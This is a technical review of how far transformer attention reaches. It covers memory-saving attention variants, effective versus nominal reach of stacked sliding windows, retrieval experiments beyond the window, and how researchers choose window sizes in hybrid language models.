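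On a character-level collection of books, a model that chooses which tokens to keep held 860 tokens in memory on average, with a maximum span of 16,000. A model with learned spans, which give each head one cut-off for all tokens, needed 2,440 to predict equally well. These numbers are memory sizes, not attention distances, but they show that keeping only selected tokens can save memory without making predictions worse.

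Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tested whether an enwik8 model used its old entries. When they cut the maximum span to 1,024 after training, the model became much worse at predicting the name "Guinea coast", which had last appeared 3,584 characters earlier. Cutting access in the same model tests this more directly than measuring a span, but this is a single example. They found that rare words and structural elements such as section titles also needed the longer span.

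### A memory that grows with its content

SeqBoat's memory has a fixed number of slots. In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, published in September 2026, the memory size depends on how many different keys the text produces. The method, LEMA for short, turns every entry of a query or key into either −1 or 1. Each head keeps a dictionary of keys and values and does two things at every token:

1. It looks up the current query. If the dictionary contains exactly that key, the head returns the stored value, and otherwise it returns zeros.
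2. It stores the current key with its value. If the key is already there, the new value replaces the old one.

Suppose a head stores each surname under a key that represents the first name before it. After "Maria Lopez", its memory links "Maria" to "Lopez", and the next "Maria" retrieves "Lopez" however many tokens later it comes. If the text then mentions "Maria Chen", "Chen" replaces "Lopez", and the head can no longer retrieve the old surname, even though its memory size hasn't changed.

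The heads in the main models use keys of 64 entries, so a dictionary could hold up to 2⁶⁴ different keys. In practice it holds far fewer, because many tokens produce the same ones. These are the averages for the largest model, which has 834 million parameters, over 32 stretches of text:

| Tokens processed | Mean entries per head | Entries as a share of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 | 319 | 15.6% |
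| 16,384 | 1,748 | 10.7% |
| 65,536 | 5,567 | 8.5% |
| 262,144 | 18,189 | 6.9% |

The text became 128 times as long while the memory became 57 times as large. The model ended with about 10.5 million entries across its 576 heads. A standard transformer of the same shape would store about 151 million key-value pairs, one per head for every token.

Larger models stored more, and so did heads with longer keys. A model with 29 million parameters stored only 700 entries per head at the longest length. In a model with 309 million parameters, heads whose keys had 8 components held an average of only 71 of the 256 possible keys. With 64 components, the average was 5,249.

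In an ordinary attention layer, each query takes more computation as the memory grows, because it has to be compared with every key. A LEMA query reads at most one entry, and the lookup takes about the same time for any dictionary size until the storage is nearly full. The dictionaries can therefore be stored in the computer's main memory instead of the scarcer memory on the graphics card. Training, however, still scales with the square of the sequence length.

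#### When LEMA's span exceeds its memory

Whether a LEMA head's average distance exceeds its memory size depends on how often the keys it looks up recur. If every word in a text looks for its own previous occurrence, the distances for any one word add up to less than the length of the text. In a long text, the average distance is therefore at most roughly the number of different words, which is also the memory size.

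The distance can be much greater if queries match a key that does not recur. Suppose a document's title produces a unique key and every other token produces the same second key. The dictionary then holds two entries. A query that matches the title's key 10,000 tokens later reads 10,000 tokens back, and the entry remains available however long the text becomes.

Repetitive text has a similar effect. In a retrieval test that hides a number among copies of one filler sentence, the dictionaries stop changing after at most L repetitions, where L is the number of layers in the model. Further copies increase the distance to the number without adding anything to the memory.

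#### What LEMA heads read

On eight stretches of 16,384 tokens, most heads in the 834-million-parameter model read mainly from nearby positions, though the later layers had more long-range heads. The dictionaries held 1,748 entries on average at that length, so the typical distance in many heads was probably well below the memory size, the opposite of the SeqBoat result. This comparison is rough because heads differ widely in how many keys they store. Plotting each head's average distance against its own number of entries would show how many heads have an average distance greater than their memory size.

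LEMA heads also have less need for an attention sink, because a query that finds no match gets zeros. Sinks are therefore a less likely explanation for the greater number of long-range heads in later layers than they would be in a softmax model. But a head could still learn to look up the first token's key when nothing else is relevant. Measuring reads of that token separately would show whether any do.

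A head can fill a large memory without ever reading from it. The 56 heads in this model that never found a matching key still stored keys and values at every token. *Latest Exact Match Attention* treats these heads as a sign that the training method needs improvement. The model also predicted text only about as well as a softmax transformer with 456 million parameters. It was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the longest distances measured were greater than any in its training. Better training could change both how much LEMA heads store and how far back they read.

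## How far stacked windows carry information

A sliding window caps the average attention distance of its own layer, but a stack of such layers can carry information from further back. In the earlier example, "were" could get information about "dogs" through "near", even though "dogs" was outside its window.

The greatest distance such relays could cover is easy to calculate, but how much information survives them is harder to establish, and the evidence from trained models is mixed.

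### Nominal reach

Let W be the window size, counting the query's own token, so that a query can attend up to W − 1 positions back. Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its own token, and the reach is zero. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, build up the rest one layer at a time. Each layer reads vectors from up to W − 1 positions back, and those vectors already contain whatever the layers below could reach:

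reach after a layer = reach after the layer below + (W − 1)

The nominal reach after L layers is therefore L(W − 1). In the earlier example, the query attends to its own word and the four before it, so W = 5.

For Mistral 7B this gives 32 × 4,095 = 131,040 tokens, almost the same as the figure from Jiang and colleagues, who multiply by the full 4,096. A token more than 131,040 positions back cannot affect the prediction. A token exactly that far back can affect it by only one route, in which all 32 layers take information from the oldest position in their windows.

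The formula applies only if every layer has a window. In the model in *InfiX-V1* (2026), the first layer uses full attention, and another full-attention layer follows every three windowed ones. Each windowed layer therefore reads vectors that may already contain information from the whole preceding text. Even so, replacing three in four full-attention layers with windowed ones, without other changes, made the model worse. Giving the windowed layers more key and value heads, while keeping their windows the same size, brought its performance close to that of the full-attention version.

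Some papers call the nominal figure "effective". Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues use "effective receptive field" for the window size times the number of layers. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LT2*, study models that run the same layers several times. Their main text calculates the "effective receptive field" as the window size times the number of passes, but their appendix estimates it at about one and a half windows, regardless of the number of passes. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) distinguishes the two figures and describes the effective one as growing much more slowly than the nominal one.

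### The argument for a short effective reach

The low estimate comes from Guangxuan Xiao, first author of the attention-sink study. According to MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, effective reach is on the order of the window size W regardless of depth, because averaging dilutes information and residual connections make it decay exponentially. Deng and colleagues give the mathematics in their appendix.

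Dilution is the first reason the effective reach is shorter than the nominal reach. If every query spreads its attention evenly over its window, each layer adds a random step of between 0 and W − 1 positions as one traces an output's sources backwards. The sum of many such steps follows a bell curve, whose standard deviation after L layers is about 0.29W√L. Deng and colleagues take twice that, 0.58W√L, as the effective reach. For Mistral's dimensions this is about 13,400 tokens, a tenth of the nominal reach.

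The idea goes back to research on convolutional networks, which process images by combining small neighbourhoods of pixels at each layer. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the influence of pixels on an output follows a bell curve. They found that the curve's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, and that residual connections (also called skip connections) make it narrower.

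A residual connection means that a transformer layer adds its output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. This preserves what the vector already contained, but attention then supplies only part of the result. The argument treats each new vector as a mixture:

new vector = α × old vector + (1 − α) × attention output

Deng and colleagues give 0.9 to 0.99 as the typical range for α. Information from d tokens back needs at least d ÷ W hops, and each hop multiplies it by 1 − α. If a token stops mattering once its influence has fallen to a fraction ε, the effective reach is

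W × ln(1/ε) ÷ ln(1/(1 − α))

With α = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 1.5 windows, or 6,300 tokens for Mistral's window. *what i've been reading* (2025), a blog post that works through the argument, gives two windows for α = 0.9. The formula does not include the number of layers, so a deeper model would not reach further.

### Where the centre of influence lies

The square-root formula gives the width of the bell curve, not the distance from its centre to the query. In an image network, each neighbourhood extends equally in all directions, so the curve stays centred on the output pixel and its width measures how far the network reaches. In causal attention, no step goes forwards, so the centre moves back by an average of (W − 1) ÷ 2 positions per layer.

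With 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, the influence is centred 65,520 tokens back. About 95% of it comes from between 52,100 and 78,900 tokens back, and almost none from the most recent 13,400. Without residual connections, effective reach would therefore grow in proportion to depth. Deng and colleagues include the centre's shift in their formula for the curve but not in their effective reach.

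Stacking layers dilutes each token's contribution, but less than the number of layers suggests. A single token at the centre of the curve supplies about 1/16,800 of the output, compared with 1/4,096 for each token in the window after one layer of evenly spread attention.

### A toy model with residual connections

Residual connections change this result greatly, because they leave most information in place at most layers. A toy model can test whether they also make reach independent of depth. It traces the output's sources backwards as before, but at each layer information stays in place with probability 0.95 (α = 0.95) and otherwise moves to a random position in the window.

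The number of hops in 32 layers follows a binomial distribution:

chance of k hops = (ways to choose k of the 32 layers) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95³²⁻ᵏ

Of the influence, 19% arrives with no hops, 33% with one, 27% with two, 14% with three and 7% with four or more. The average is 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 hops. Each hop covers 2,047.5 tokens on average, so the average source is 3,276 tokens back.

The same calculation for other depths, with the same window, gives:

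| Layers | Nominal reach | Average distance of influence | Share from beyond one window | Share from beyond 1.5 windows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 32,760 | 819 | 3% | 1% |
| 16 | 65,520 | 1,638 | 11% | 4% |
| 32 | 131,040 | 3,276 | 32% | 17% |
| 64 | 262,080 | 6,552 | 68% | 49% |

Under these assumptions, a model with twice as many layers reaches twice as far back on average. In the 64-layer model, almost half the influence comes from beyond the supposed limit of 1.5 windows.

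The exponential formula doesn't capture this because it includes how much each hop reduces the influence but not the number of layers where the hop could happen. It gives two hops 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the influence, but there are 496 ways to choose two layers out of 32, and together they account for 27%. A constant in front of the exponential could make up the difference, but it would have to grow with depth.

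The conclusion also holds if reach means the distance at which a single token's influence falls to 1% of that of the token just before the query. In the toy model, this distance is about 2 windows with 8 layers and 3.8 windows with 32.

The argument's practical conclusion holds up better. With 32 layers, 99% of the influence comes from the last 2.9 windows, or about 12,000 tokens. That is twice what the exponential formula gives, but only 9% of the nominal reach of 131,000 tokens. The nominal reach therefore still greatly overstates how much text Mistral 7B can use.

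The figures depend heavily on the hop share. At 32 layers, 2% of the influence comes from beyond the window if the hop share is 1%, and 69% if it is 10%. Both hop shares lie within the range that Deng and colleagues call typical, so the toy model cannot predict a real model's effective reach without a measurement of its hop share.

Information could also travel farther or less far in real attention than in the toy model. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one token passes on that token's information with little dilution, while a head that attends to an attention sink passes on almost nothing. Later layers can also amplify a small component of a vector, so 1% of the influence could decide the next token if it points to the right answer.

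### What survives after a token leaves the window

DeLise and Cromelin tested whether trained models can still use a token after losing direct access to it. The models processed each text one token at a time and stored the keys and values of only the last 512 tokens. They never recomputed the stored keys and values, so these could contain information about tokens that had already been dropped. As a control, the models also processed just the last 512 tokens from scratch, which removes any such information.

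The text gave a secret code, continued with filler and ended by asking for the code. DeLise and Cromelin compared the model's scores for four possible codes, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In one version the code followed a short introduction, and in another a longer one. With the code 513 tokens before the end of the prompt, no query at the last position could attend to it directly. These are the shares of correct answers:

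| Model | Short introduction, 513 tokens back | Long introduction, 513 tokens back | Long introduction, 521 tokens back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | 30% | near 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | 35% | near 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 98% | 96% |

Some trained models can therefore relay information between layers, even though nobody trained them for this test. However, the distances are very short. The code is 513 to 521 tokens back, only just outside the window, and two hops are enough to retrieve it.

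A harder version used greater distances. The text began with a notice that the secret code would follow a certain marker, such as "<Q3>". Then came 32 to 1,024 tokens of filler, the marker and code, and more filler. In the trials where the code had left the store, it was 543 to 767 tokens from the end of the text. When the first stretch of filler was shorter than the window, Muse Glimmer averaged 95.4% correct and Mistral 54.2%. When it was at least 512 tokens long, they averaged 62.9% and 39.9%, while the other three models stayed close to 25%.

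Even the furthest code was only 1.5 windows back, so these results do not contradict the low estimate of effective reach. The announcement is a better test, because it could be about 1,800 tokens, or 3.5 windows, from the end. But it only had to affect how the model processed the code when the code appeared, so information about the announcement did not have to reach the end of the text separately.

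Mistral and Muse Glimmer were both designed with sliding windows, so they might have learned to pass information along. Mistral uses windows in every layer, and Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, uses them in three layers out of four. Llama and the two Qwen models attend to the full text. DeLise and Cromelin point out that the models also differ in size, training and numerical precision, so only a comparison of models trained identically apart from the window could show whether the windows explain the difference.

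#### Why Mistral failed a similar test

The hidden-number test by Kannekanti and colleagues gave the opposite result for Mistral 7B with its normal window of 4,096 tokens. The model missed all 92 numbers outside the window, although every one was well within its nominal reach. It also failed another 12 trials with higher-precision weights.

The amount of information needed probably explains part of the difference. Choosing among four codes takes two bits, and writing out a five-digit number takes more than 16. A relay that passes on only a little information about the answer could therefore be enough for the first task but not the second. Mistral's wrong answers are compatible with this. For numbers far outside the window, it wrote phrases like "the pass key". For numbers just outside, it usually produced digits such as "1234567890", so it may have retained that the answer was a number but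 not which one, though in some of these trials the words next to the number may still have been inside the window.

The tests also used different versions of Mistral 7B and different window sizes. If the second test gave the model four candidate numbers and compared its scores for them, it would show whether any information about the right one gets through. For now, the two results suggest that stacked windows can pass on partial information from just outside the window, but can't reliably pass on an exact string.

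### Whether windowed layers carry information in hybrid models

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, asked which layers carry distant information when a model mixes full attention with a more efficient kind. They trained 18-layer models with about 0.2 billion parameters on texts of up to 16,000 tokens. The models alternated full-attention layers with efficient ones. The efficient layers used windows of 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens in three of the models and were recurrent in three others.

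Restricting the full-attention layers to about the last 2,048 tokens after training sharply raised prediction error on government reports in every hybrid. Applying the same limit to the cheaper layers instead made little difference. Error was measured only on words that a reference model predicted much better with the whole report than with a nearby excerpt.

The first result is informative only for the recurrent layers, because a limit of 2,048 tokens doesn't change a layer whose window is already that size or smaller. Recurrent layers could in principle carry information from the start of the text, but losing that ability hardly affected them. Their limit was also slightly looser, since Qiao and colleagues had to approximate it by restarting the running state, which left each token with between 2,049 and 3,072 tokens of past context.

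The second result is more relevant to stacked windows. Limiting the full-attention layers to 2,048 tokens turns the model with 2,048-token windows into a stack of 18 windowed layers, with a nominal reach of about 36,900 tokens, more than twice the length of the texts. Even the model with 128-token windows has a nominal reach of about 19,600. Information from anywhere in a text could still have reached the end through relays, yet the models got much worse at predicting the words that depend on it.

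These models were trained with full attention in half their layers, so they had little need to learn to relay information from window to window. A model trained with windows in every layer might do better. Window size also affects how quickly the full-attention layers learn to retrieve distant text, so the trained models differed in more than their windows.

Qiao and colleagues also looked for the layers where distant information arrives. They hid one of eight possible numbers in a 16,000-token text and trained a simple classifier to identify it from the last token's vector after each layer. In the hybrids, the classifier's accuracy rose almost entirely at full-attention layers in the middle of the model. The layers between them added little and sometimes lowered it. In the model with full attention throughout, accuracy rose steadily across the middle layers.

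### Why layer spans do not add up to the model's reach

It is tempting to measure the average attention distance of each layer and add the results to find out how far the model reaches. In the toy model, each layer's average attention distance is 2,047.5 tokens, which adds up to 65,520 over 32 layers. The average distance of influence is only 3,276 tokens, a twentieth of that, because attention supplies only 5% of each new vector. Weighting each layer's span by the share that attention supplies would correct for this:

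average distance of influence = sum over layers of (hop share × average attention distance)

The weighted sum still assumes that where one layer attends is unrelated to where the next one does. Suppose that in the first layer commas attend 1,000 tokens back and all other tokens attend to the previous token. If the second layer attends only to words, the distant information at the commas never reaches its output, but if it attends mainly to commas, most of its output could come from more than 1,000 tokens back. Each layer's average attention distance could be the same in both cases.

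Measuring influence directly avoids having to add up spans across layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, Qiao and colleagues calculated how strongly predictions at the end of a long document respond to a tiny change in the vector of each earlier token. The response fell with distance until about 2,048 tokens back, then levelled off. Llama has full attention in every layer, so this result doesn't measure how information passes from one window to another. The same calculation on Mistral 7B, with its sliding window enabled, would show how quickly influence falls beyond 4,096 tokens.

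## Setting a window from measured or learned spans

Measured attention distances have been the least useful guide to choosing a window. This method measures how far a layer attends without a window, then sets the window somewhat larger. Researchers have got better guidance from letting training set a separate limit for each head, and from shortening the memory of selected layers to see whether predictions got worse. Newer experiments show that a model adapts to its window during training, so studying a model that never had a window cannot settle which size would be best.

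### Reading the window off measured distances

Manakul and Gales wanted to use BART to summarize podcast transcripts. The transcripts averaged about 5,700 tokens, but BART's encoder accepts only 1,024, and full attention's training memory grows with the square of the input length. They therefore built LoBART, which keeps BART's trained weights but limits each encoder token's attention to a window of W tokens, half on each side.

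To choose W, they measured the average attention distance in BART's encoder, which was around 250 to 350 tokens. They advised a window above 700 tokens, so that half the window would exceed the average distance. Further training on other data changed these distances little, which suggested that BART had learned its attention pattern in pretraining. A window wide enough for that pattern should therefore make better use of BART's existing weights.

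They trained versions with different input lengths and windows, up to the limit of a graphics card with 32 GiB of memory. ROUGE scores measure how much a summary overlaps with a human-written one, in single words (ROUGE-1), word pairs (ROUGE-2) and the longest shared sequence (ROUGE-L):

| Maximum input | Window | Training memory | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
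| 1,024 | Full attention | 8.9 GiB | 26.43 | 9.22 | 18.35 |
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 14.2 GiB | 26.44 | 9.26 | 18.25 |
| 2,048 | Full attention | 14.5 GiB | 26.63 | 9.41 | 18.65 |
| 4,096 | 256 | 14.1 GiB | 26.66 | 9.22 | 18.33 |
| 4,096 | 512 | 16.7 GiB | 26.75 | 9.54 | 18.54 |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 22.0 GiB | 27.02 | 9.57 | 18.78 |
| 8,192 | 512 | 27.1 GiB | 26.90 | 9.47 | 18.50 |

The model with 8,192 tokens of input and a window of 512 did worse than the one with 4,096 tokens and a window of 1,024. Manakul and Gales suggest that its window was too small because it was under 700. But the two models also differ in input length. A run with 8,192 tokens and a window of 1,024 would separate the two effects, but it would probably have needed about 38 GiB of memory, more than the card had.

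Comparisons that change only one variable give weaker support. With 4,096 tokens of input, doubling the window from 256 to 512 raised the three scores by 0.09, 0.32 and 0.21. Doubling it again to 1,024 raised them by 0.27, 0.03 and 0.24, so the scores don't seem to change unusually at a window of around 700. With 2,048 tokens of input, full attention beat a window of 1,024 on all three scores and needed only 0.3 GiB more memory.

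#### Why the average is a poor guide

BART's average attention distance depends heavily on the length of its input. A layer that spreads its attention evenly over 1,024 tokens would average 341, which is within the measured range. With 2,048 tokens, the same layer would average 683, and the rule would give a window of nearly 1,400, even though the layer would still be spreading its attention evenly.

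The average also doesn't show how much attention a window would keep. For evenly spread attention over N tokens, a window that extends d tokens to each side loses this share:

(N − d) × (N − d − 1) ÷ N²

With N = 1,024, a window of 700 loses 43% of the attention and a window of 1,024 loses 25%. Keeping 90% would take a window of about 1,400.

Heads that attend less evenly could lose much more of their attention, or none, because an average distance of 300 tokens guarantees only that at least 14% of the attention lies within 350 tokens.

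A window of 700 tokens also would not preserve the average distance from which it was derived. Attention spread evenly over that window has an average distance of about 175 tokens. An average of 250 to 350 tokens would require a window of 1,000 to 1,400 tokens if attention were spread evenly.

A histogram of each head's attention distances shows how much attention a window of any size would keep, but not whether losing the rest would hurt the model's predictions. Testing that requires changing the model's access to distant tokens.

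### Letting training choose each span

In the adaptive-span method of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, a trainable number z sets each head's span. A mask multiplies the exponential of every score before the head divides by the total:

mask at distance x = min(max((R + z − x) ÷ R, 0), 1)

R sets the width of the fade and was 32 characters in the experiments. If z is 100, a character 100 positions back counts fully, one 116 back counts half, and one 132 or more back doesn't count. The weights still sum to one. The fade must be gradual so that a small change in z produces a small change in the prediction, which the training method can use to adjust z.

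Training then minimizes

prediction loss + (λ ÷ M) × sum of z over all heads

where M is the number of heads per layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.000002 and eight heads, lengthening one head's span by 1,000 characters has to reduce the prediction loss by at least 0.00025 to be worthwhile.

The 12-layer model's spans averaged 314 characters, while those of a 24-layer version with the same limit of 8,192 averaged only 245. The 24-layer version had an error of 1.07 bits per character on text8, a collection of Wikipedia text. Transformer-XL, an earlier design that stores vectors from previous text, had an error of 1.08 with 24 layers and an average span of 3,800, and it needed more than twice as much computation per character.

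Spans varied widely between heads, which the averages don't show. In a 12-layer model with a span limit of 4,096 characters, the lowest five layers all had the minimum span of 32 characters, while a few heads in the upper layers had spans of several thousand. Spans tended to grow with depth, but not steadily.

A designer therefore shouldn't use the average learned span as a window for the whole model. If 89 of a model's 96 heads have spans of 32 characters and the other 7 have spans of 4,000, the average is 321. A window of that length would be about ten times longer than most of the heads need and too short for the other 7. The average also overstates the possible memory savings. Heads in the same layer share stored vectors in this design, so the layer has to keep enough of them for its longest span.

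#### How far the penalty produces short spans

Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that spans did not grow beyond about 4,000 characters at their longest limit, 8,192, so they weakened the penalty by cutting λ to a quarter of its usual value. The length of the longest spans, at least, depended on how strong a penalty they chose.

The initial value of z may also matter. Every z began at zero, and the heads in the lowest five layers finished with the span they started with. The mask is constant outside its 32-character fade, so a small change in z affects only the characters within the fade. If a head has a span of 100, a very useful character 2,000 positions back therefore produces no gradient to lengthen that span. For the span to grow that far, each successive stretch must contain characters useful enough to outweigh the penalty.

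However, the accuracy results suggest that the penalty did little harm. The larger model predicted text as well as a model with spans 15 times as long. Raising the limit also improved predictions more for models with learned spans than for models with fixed ones, so at least some heads learned to use the extra distance.

Another experiment suggests that different sets of spans can work equally well. In a variant of the method, each head's span depends on the current character and tends to lengthen at the start of a word. Under a limit of 1,024, these spans averaged 149 characters, compared with 123 for the ordinary method, but both models had the same error.

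To test how much the result depends on the method, one could train the same model with several values of λ, and with spans that start long instead of short. If the lowest layers' spans started at 4,096 characters and still shrank to 32, that would be much better evidence that those layers don't need distant text.

### Changing the memory layer by layer

Rae and Razavi fixed the memory length of each layer, without using a penalty, and compared the trained models. Each model was a 24-layer Transformer-XL trained on enwik8. It processed text in blocks of 384 characters, and each layer could also attend to stored vectors from before the block. A long memory held 2,304 characters in training and 6,000 in testing, while a short one held 128. All the models had the same number of trainable weights, so they differed only in which layers had access to distant text.

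| Layers with a long memory | Memory in the other layers | Error, bits per character |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 24 | None | 0.9846 |
| 4, evenly spaced | 128 | 0.9916 |
| 4, in the middle | 128 | 1.01 |
| 4, evenly spaced | 512 | 0.974 |

Twenty of the 24 long memories could therefore be removed with a loss increase of 0.007 bits per character. In training, removing them reduced peak memory use from 3.4 GB to 1.1 GB and halved the time per character.

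The placement of the long memories mattered more than their number. Twelve in the lower half of the model did worse than one in the last layer. One in the lowest layer did worst of the arrangements whose progress was plotted. Twelve spread over the whole model did slightly better than 24.

Rae and Razavi suggest the usual reason, that a model has to combine local pieces first, here characters into words and names. Combining characters can't be the whole reason, because the pattern also appeared in an 18-layer model that read whole words. Its perplexity was 18.3 with long memories in every layer, 18.4 with three long memories spaced evenly, 18.6 with three in the last layers and 20.1 with three in the first. This model may still have needed to combine words into phrases first.

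The result agrees with the short spans that the adaptive-span model learned in its lowest layers, and it does not depend on a penalty or a starting value. In Mistral-7B, Oskin found that the heads most attentive to distant function words were in layer 0, where this attention barely helped prediction. Choosing a window to keep that attention could therefore have led to the opposite result, a long window in the layer where it was least likely to help.

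The best model had a memory of 512 in the twenty other layers. Its error was about 0.011 lower than that of the model with 24 long memories, and lengthening the shorter memories beyond 512 made predictions worse again. Less access to distant text can evidently help, but Rae and Razavi did not test why. They trained each arrangement only once, so chance could account for part of the 0.011 difference. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between perplexities of 18.4 and 20.1.

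The experiments lack a useful comparison with a model that has a memory of about 1,430 entries in every layer. At test time, it would take about the same space as 4 memories of 6,000 and 20 of 512, which hold 34,240 entries in total, about a quarter of what 24 long memories hold. Testing it would show whether a few long memories are better than many medium ones, which is the choice a designer with a fixed amount of memory faces.

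### How the window changes what a model learns

Many newer models combine windowed layers with others that can access the whole text, through either full attention or a running state. In these hybrids, the window size also affects how much the long-range layers learn, because windowed layers with a large window can handle much of what the long-range layers would otherwise learn to handle.

#### Shorter windows can improve long-range retrieval

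Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, studied this in a hybrid called SWAX. It alternates windowed attention with xLSTM layers, which summarize the past in a running state of fixed size. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on sequences of 16,000 tokens, changing only the window. Perplexity is for computer code, and the last column is the average score on twelve short tasks:

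| Window in training | Perplexity | Short tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 2.551 | 39.8% |
| 256 | 2.540 | 40.6% |
| 512 | 2.546 | 40.7% |
| 1,024 | 2.538 | 40.5% |
| 2,048 | 2.523 | 40.9% |
| 128 or 2,048 at random | 2.502 | 40.8% |

The window of 2,048 tokens was the best fixed window on both measures but the worst at retrieving facts hidden in long texts. Averaged over tasks and lengths, the model with a window of 128 scored 16 percentage points higher than the model with a window of 2,048. That was a relative improvement of 89%, which implies scores of about 34% for the shorter window and 18% for the longer one. When a single fact was hidden in 131,000 tokens, models with shorter windows found it about 30% of the time, while the model with a window of 2,048 almost never did.

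Cabannes and colleagues think this happens because most of the information that helps predict a token lies within the previous 2,048 tokens. With a window of that size, the model can rely on precise attention during training, so the xLSTM layers are trained little to carry information. A shorter window forces the model to use those layers.

The model in the last row of the table provides a test of this explanation. For the first nine-tenths of training, it used a window of 128 for half of the batches and 2,048 for the others. After that, it used only 2,048. When tested with a window of 2,048, it retrieved distant facts about as well as the model with a window of 128. The damage therefore comes from training with a long window all the time, not from using one at test time. Training with random windows also helped models with 7 billion parameters.

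The effect is clearest for hidden facts. When the team replaced xLSTM with another recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet, a constant window of 2,048 again did worst at retrieving them, scoring 28.8% compared with 40.6% for a window of 128. But it did best on two broader sets of long-text tasks, LongBench (11.4% compared with 9.1%) and BABILong (9.0% compared with 3.7%). These scores are so low that they are weak evidence for choosing a window for a stronger model, but they show that relying on a retrieval test alone could lead to the wrong choice.

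#### A running summary beyond the window

*RATTENTION* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) makes small windows workable in a different way. Its windowed layers also use linear attention to keep a running summary of every token that has left the window. The linear attention uses the same queries, keys and values as the window attention, so it adds almost no parameters. Every fourth layer has full attention.

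They trained models with 3 billion parameters on texts of 4,096 tokens and tested retrieval on longer ones, without further training:

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention in every layer | 80.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Window of 2,048, no summary | 73.5% | 6.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Window of 1,024 with summary | 73.9% | 53.9% | 40.0% | 20.8% |
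| Window of 512 with summary | 80.8% | 66.3% | 50.8% | 29.6% |

The last two rows differ only in the window, and the smaller window did better at every length. Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation as the SWAX study, that a smaller window puts more pressure on the layer to handle tokens outside it. The table doesn't include a model with a window of 512 but without a summary, so it doesn't show how much the small window would achieve alone.

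They also conclude that a window of 512 with a summary matches full attention on ordinary tasks, but the results are compatible with either a minimum of 512 or a smaller one. Without a summary, the 3-billion-parameter models scored 28.0%, 32.9% and 29.5% on school math problems with windows of 512, 1,024 and 2,048. With a summary, 12-billion-parameter models scored between 26.6% and 30.9% with windows from 32 to 512, in no consistent order. Differences of three or four points therefore seem to arise by chance.

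Wang and colleagues reject the common rule of thumb that the number of layers times the window size should be at least the context length. Their 3-billion-parameter model has 42 windowed layers, so a window of only 98 tokens would satisfy the rule for a 4,096-token text. Multiplying layers by window size gives the nominal reach, which greatly overstates how far stacked windows carry information.

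#### The best window can change during training

Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, found that whether short or long windows work better depends on the stage of training. Their hybrids have three windowed layers for every layer with full attention. They first trained models on 50 billion tokens in texts of up to 4,096 tokens. After this stage, shorter windows gave better results on texts longer than those in training, as in the other two studies.

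They next trained the models on another 5 billion tokens in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. This time, enlarging the window beyond 128 improved results on long texts. In models with 376 million and 776 million parameters, 2,048 was the best of the sizes tested up to 4,096.

With the window still at 128, the extra training greatly improved predictions near the start of a text but hardly improved them further on. The query and key matrices also changed much more in the windowed layers than in the full-attention layers. Training on long texts was apparently improving mainly the models' short-range attention. A larger window at least lets the windowed layers learn from more distant tokens.

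However, Liu and colleagues changed the rotary base along with the window, from 10,000 for a window of 128 to 50 million for one of 2,048. The rotary base controls how attention encodes distances. A different training objective, which emphasizes tokens that depend on distant text, also helped, so a larger window may not be the only remedy.

The findings can be reconciled, as both suggest training with short windows first and longer ones at the end. In the models of Liu and colleagues, the full-attention layers learned to retrieve distant text alongside short windows before the windows grew. The second stage, with the longer windows, made up about 9% of all training tokens. The best schedule in the SWAX study was similar, with short windows in half of the batches and a window of 2,048 for the last 10% of training. This evidence comes from models with at most 7 billion parameters, much smaller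 than the leading ones.

### Windows in current models

Developers have moved towards smaller windows, but still disagree by a factor of four or more:

| Model | Window | Layers with a window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 4,096 | All 32 |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 4,096 | Every other layer |
| gpt-oss (2025) | 128 | Every other layer |
| ZGCM-1 (2026) | 128 | 27 of 32 |
| InfiX-V1 (2026) | 512 | 30 of 42 |

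Wang and colleagues call the 4,096-token windows of Mistral and Gemma conservative, because they cover half of the 8,192 tokens used in pretraining. Windows of that size save nothing on shorter texts. In a model with windows in three of every four layers, reducing the windows from 4,096 to 1,024 tokens cuts the cache for a 4,096-token text by 56%. According to Liu and colleagues, MiMo-V2.5, a recent open model from Xiaomi, has a window of 128 tokens.

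InfiX-V1, released in November 2026, uses 14 billion of its 209 billion parameters for each token. Its developers chose a window of 512 tokens as a compromise between performance and efficiency on long texts. The comparisons in *InfiX-V1* all use that window and vary the heads, so they give no evidence that 512 is better than 128 or 2,048.

A windowed layer's other dimensions also matter. In a test model with 16 billion parameters, replacing full attention with windows in two thirds of the layers lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 30.3 to 29.1. In a second set of runs, with slightly more training and eleven benchmarks, the full-attention model scored 35.6, while a hybrid with twice as many key and value heads in its windowed layers scored 34.5. Also enlarging the queries and keys in those layers from 128 to 192 entries raised the hybrid's score to 36.5.

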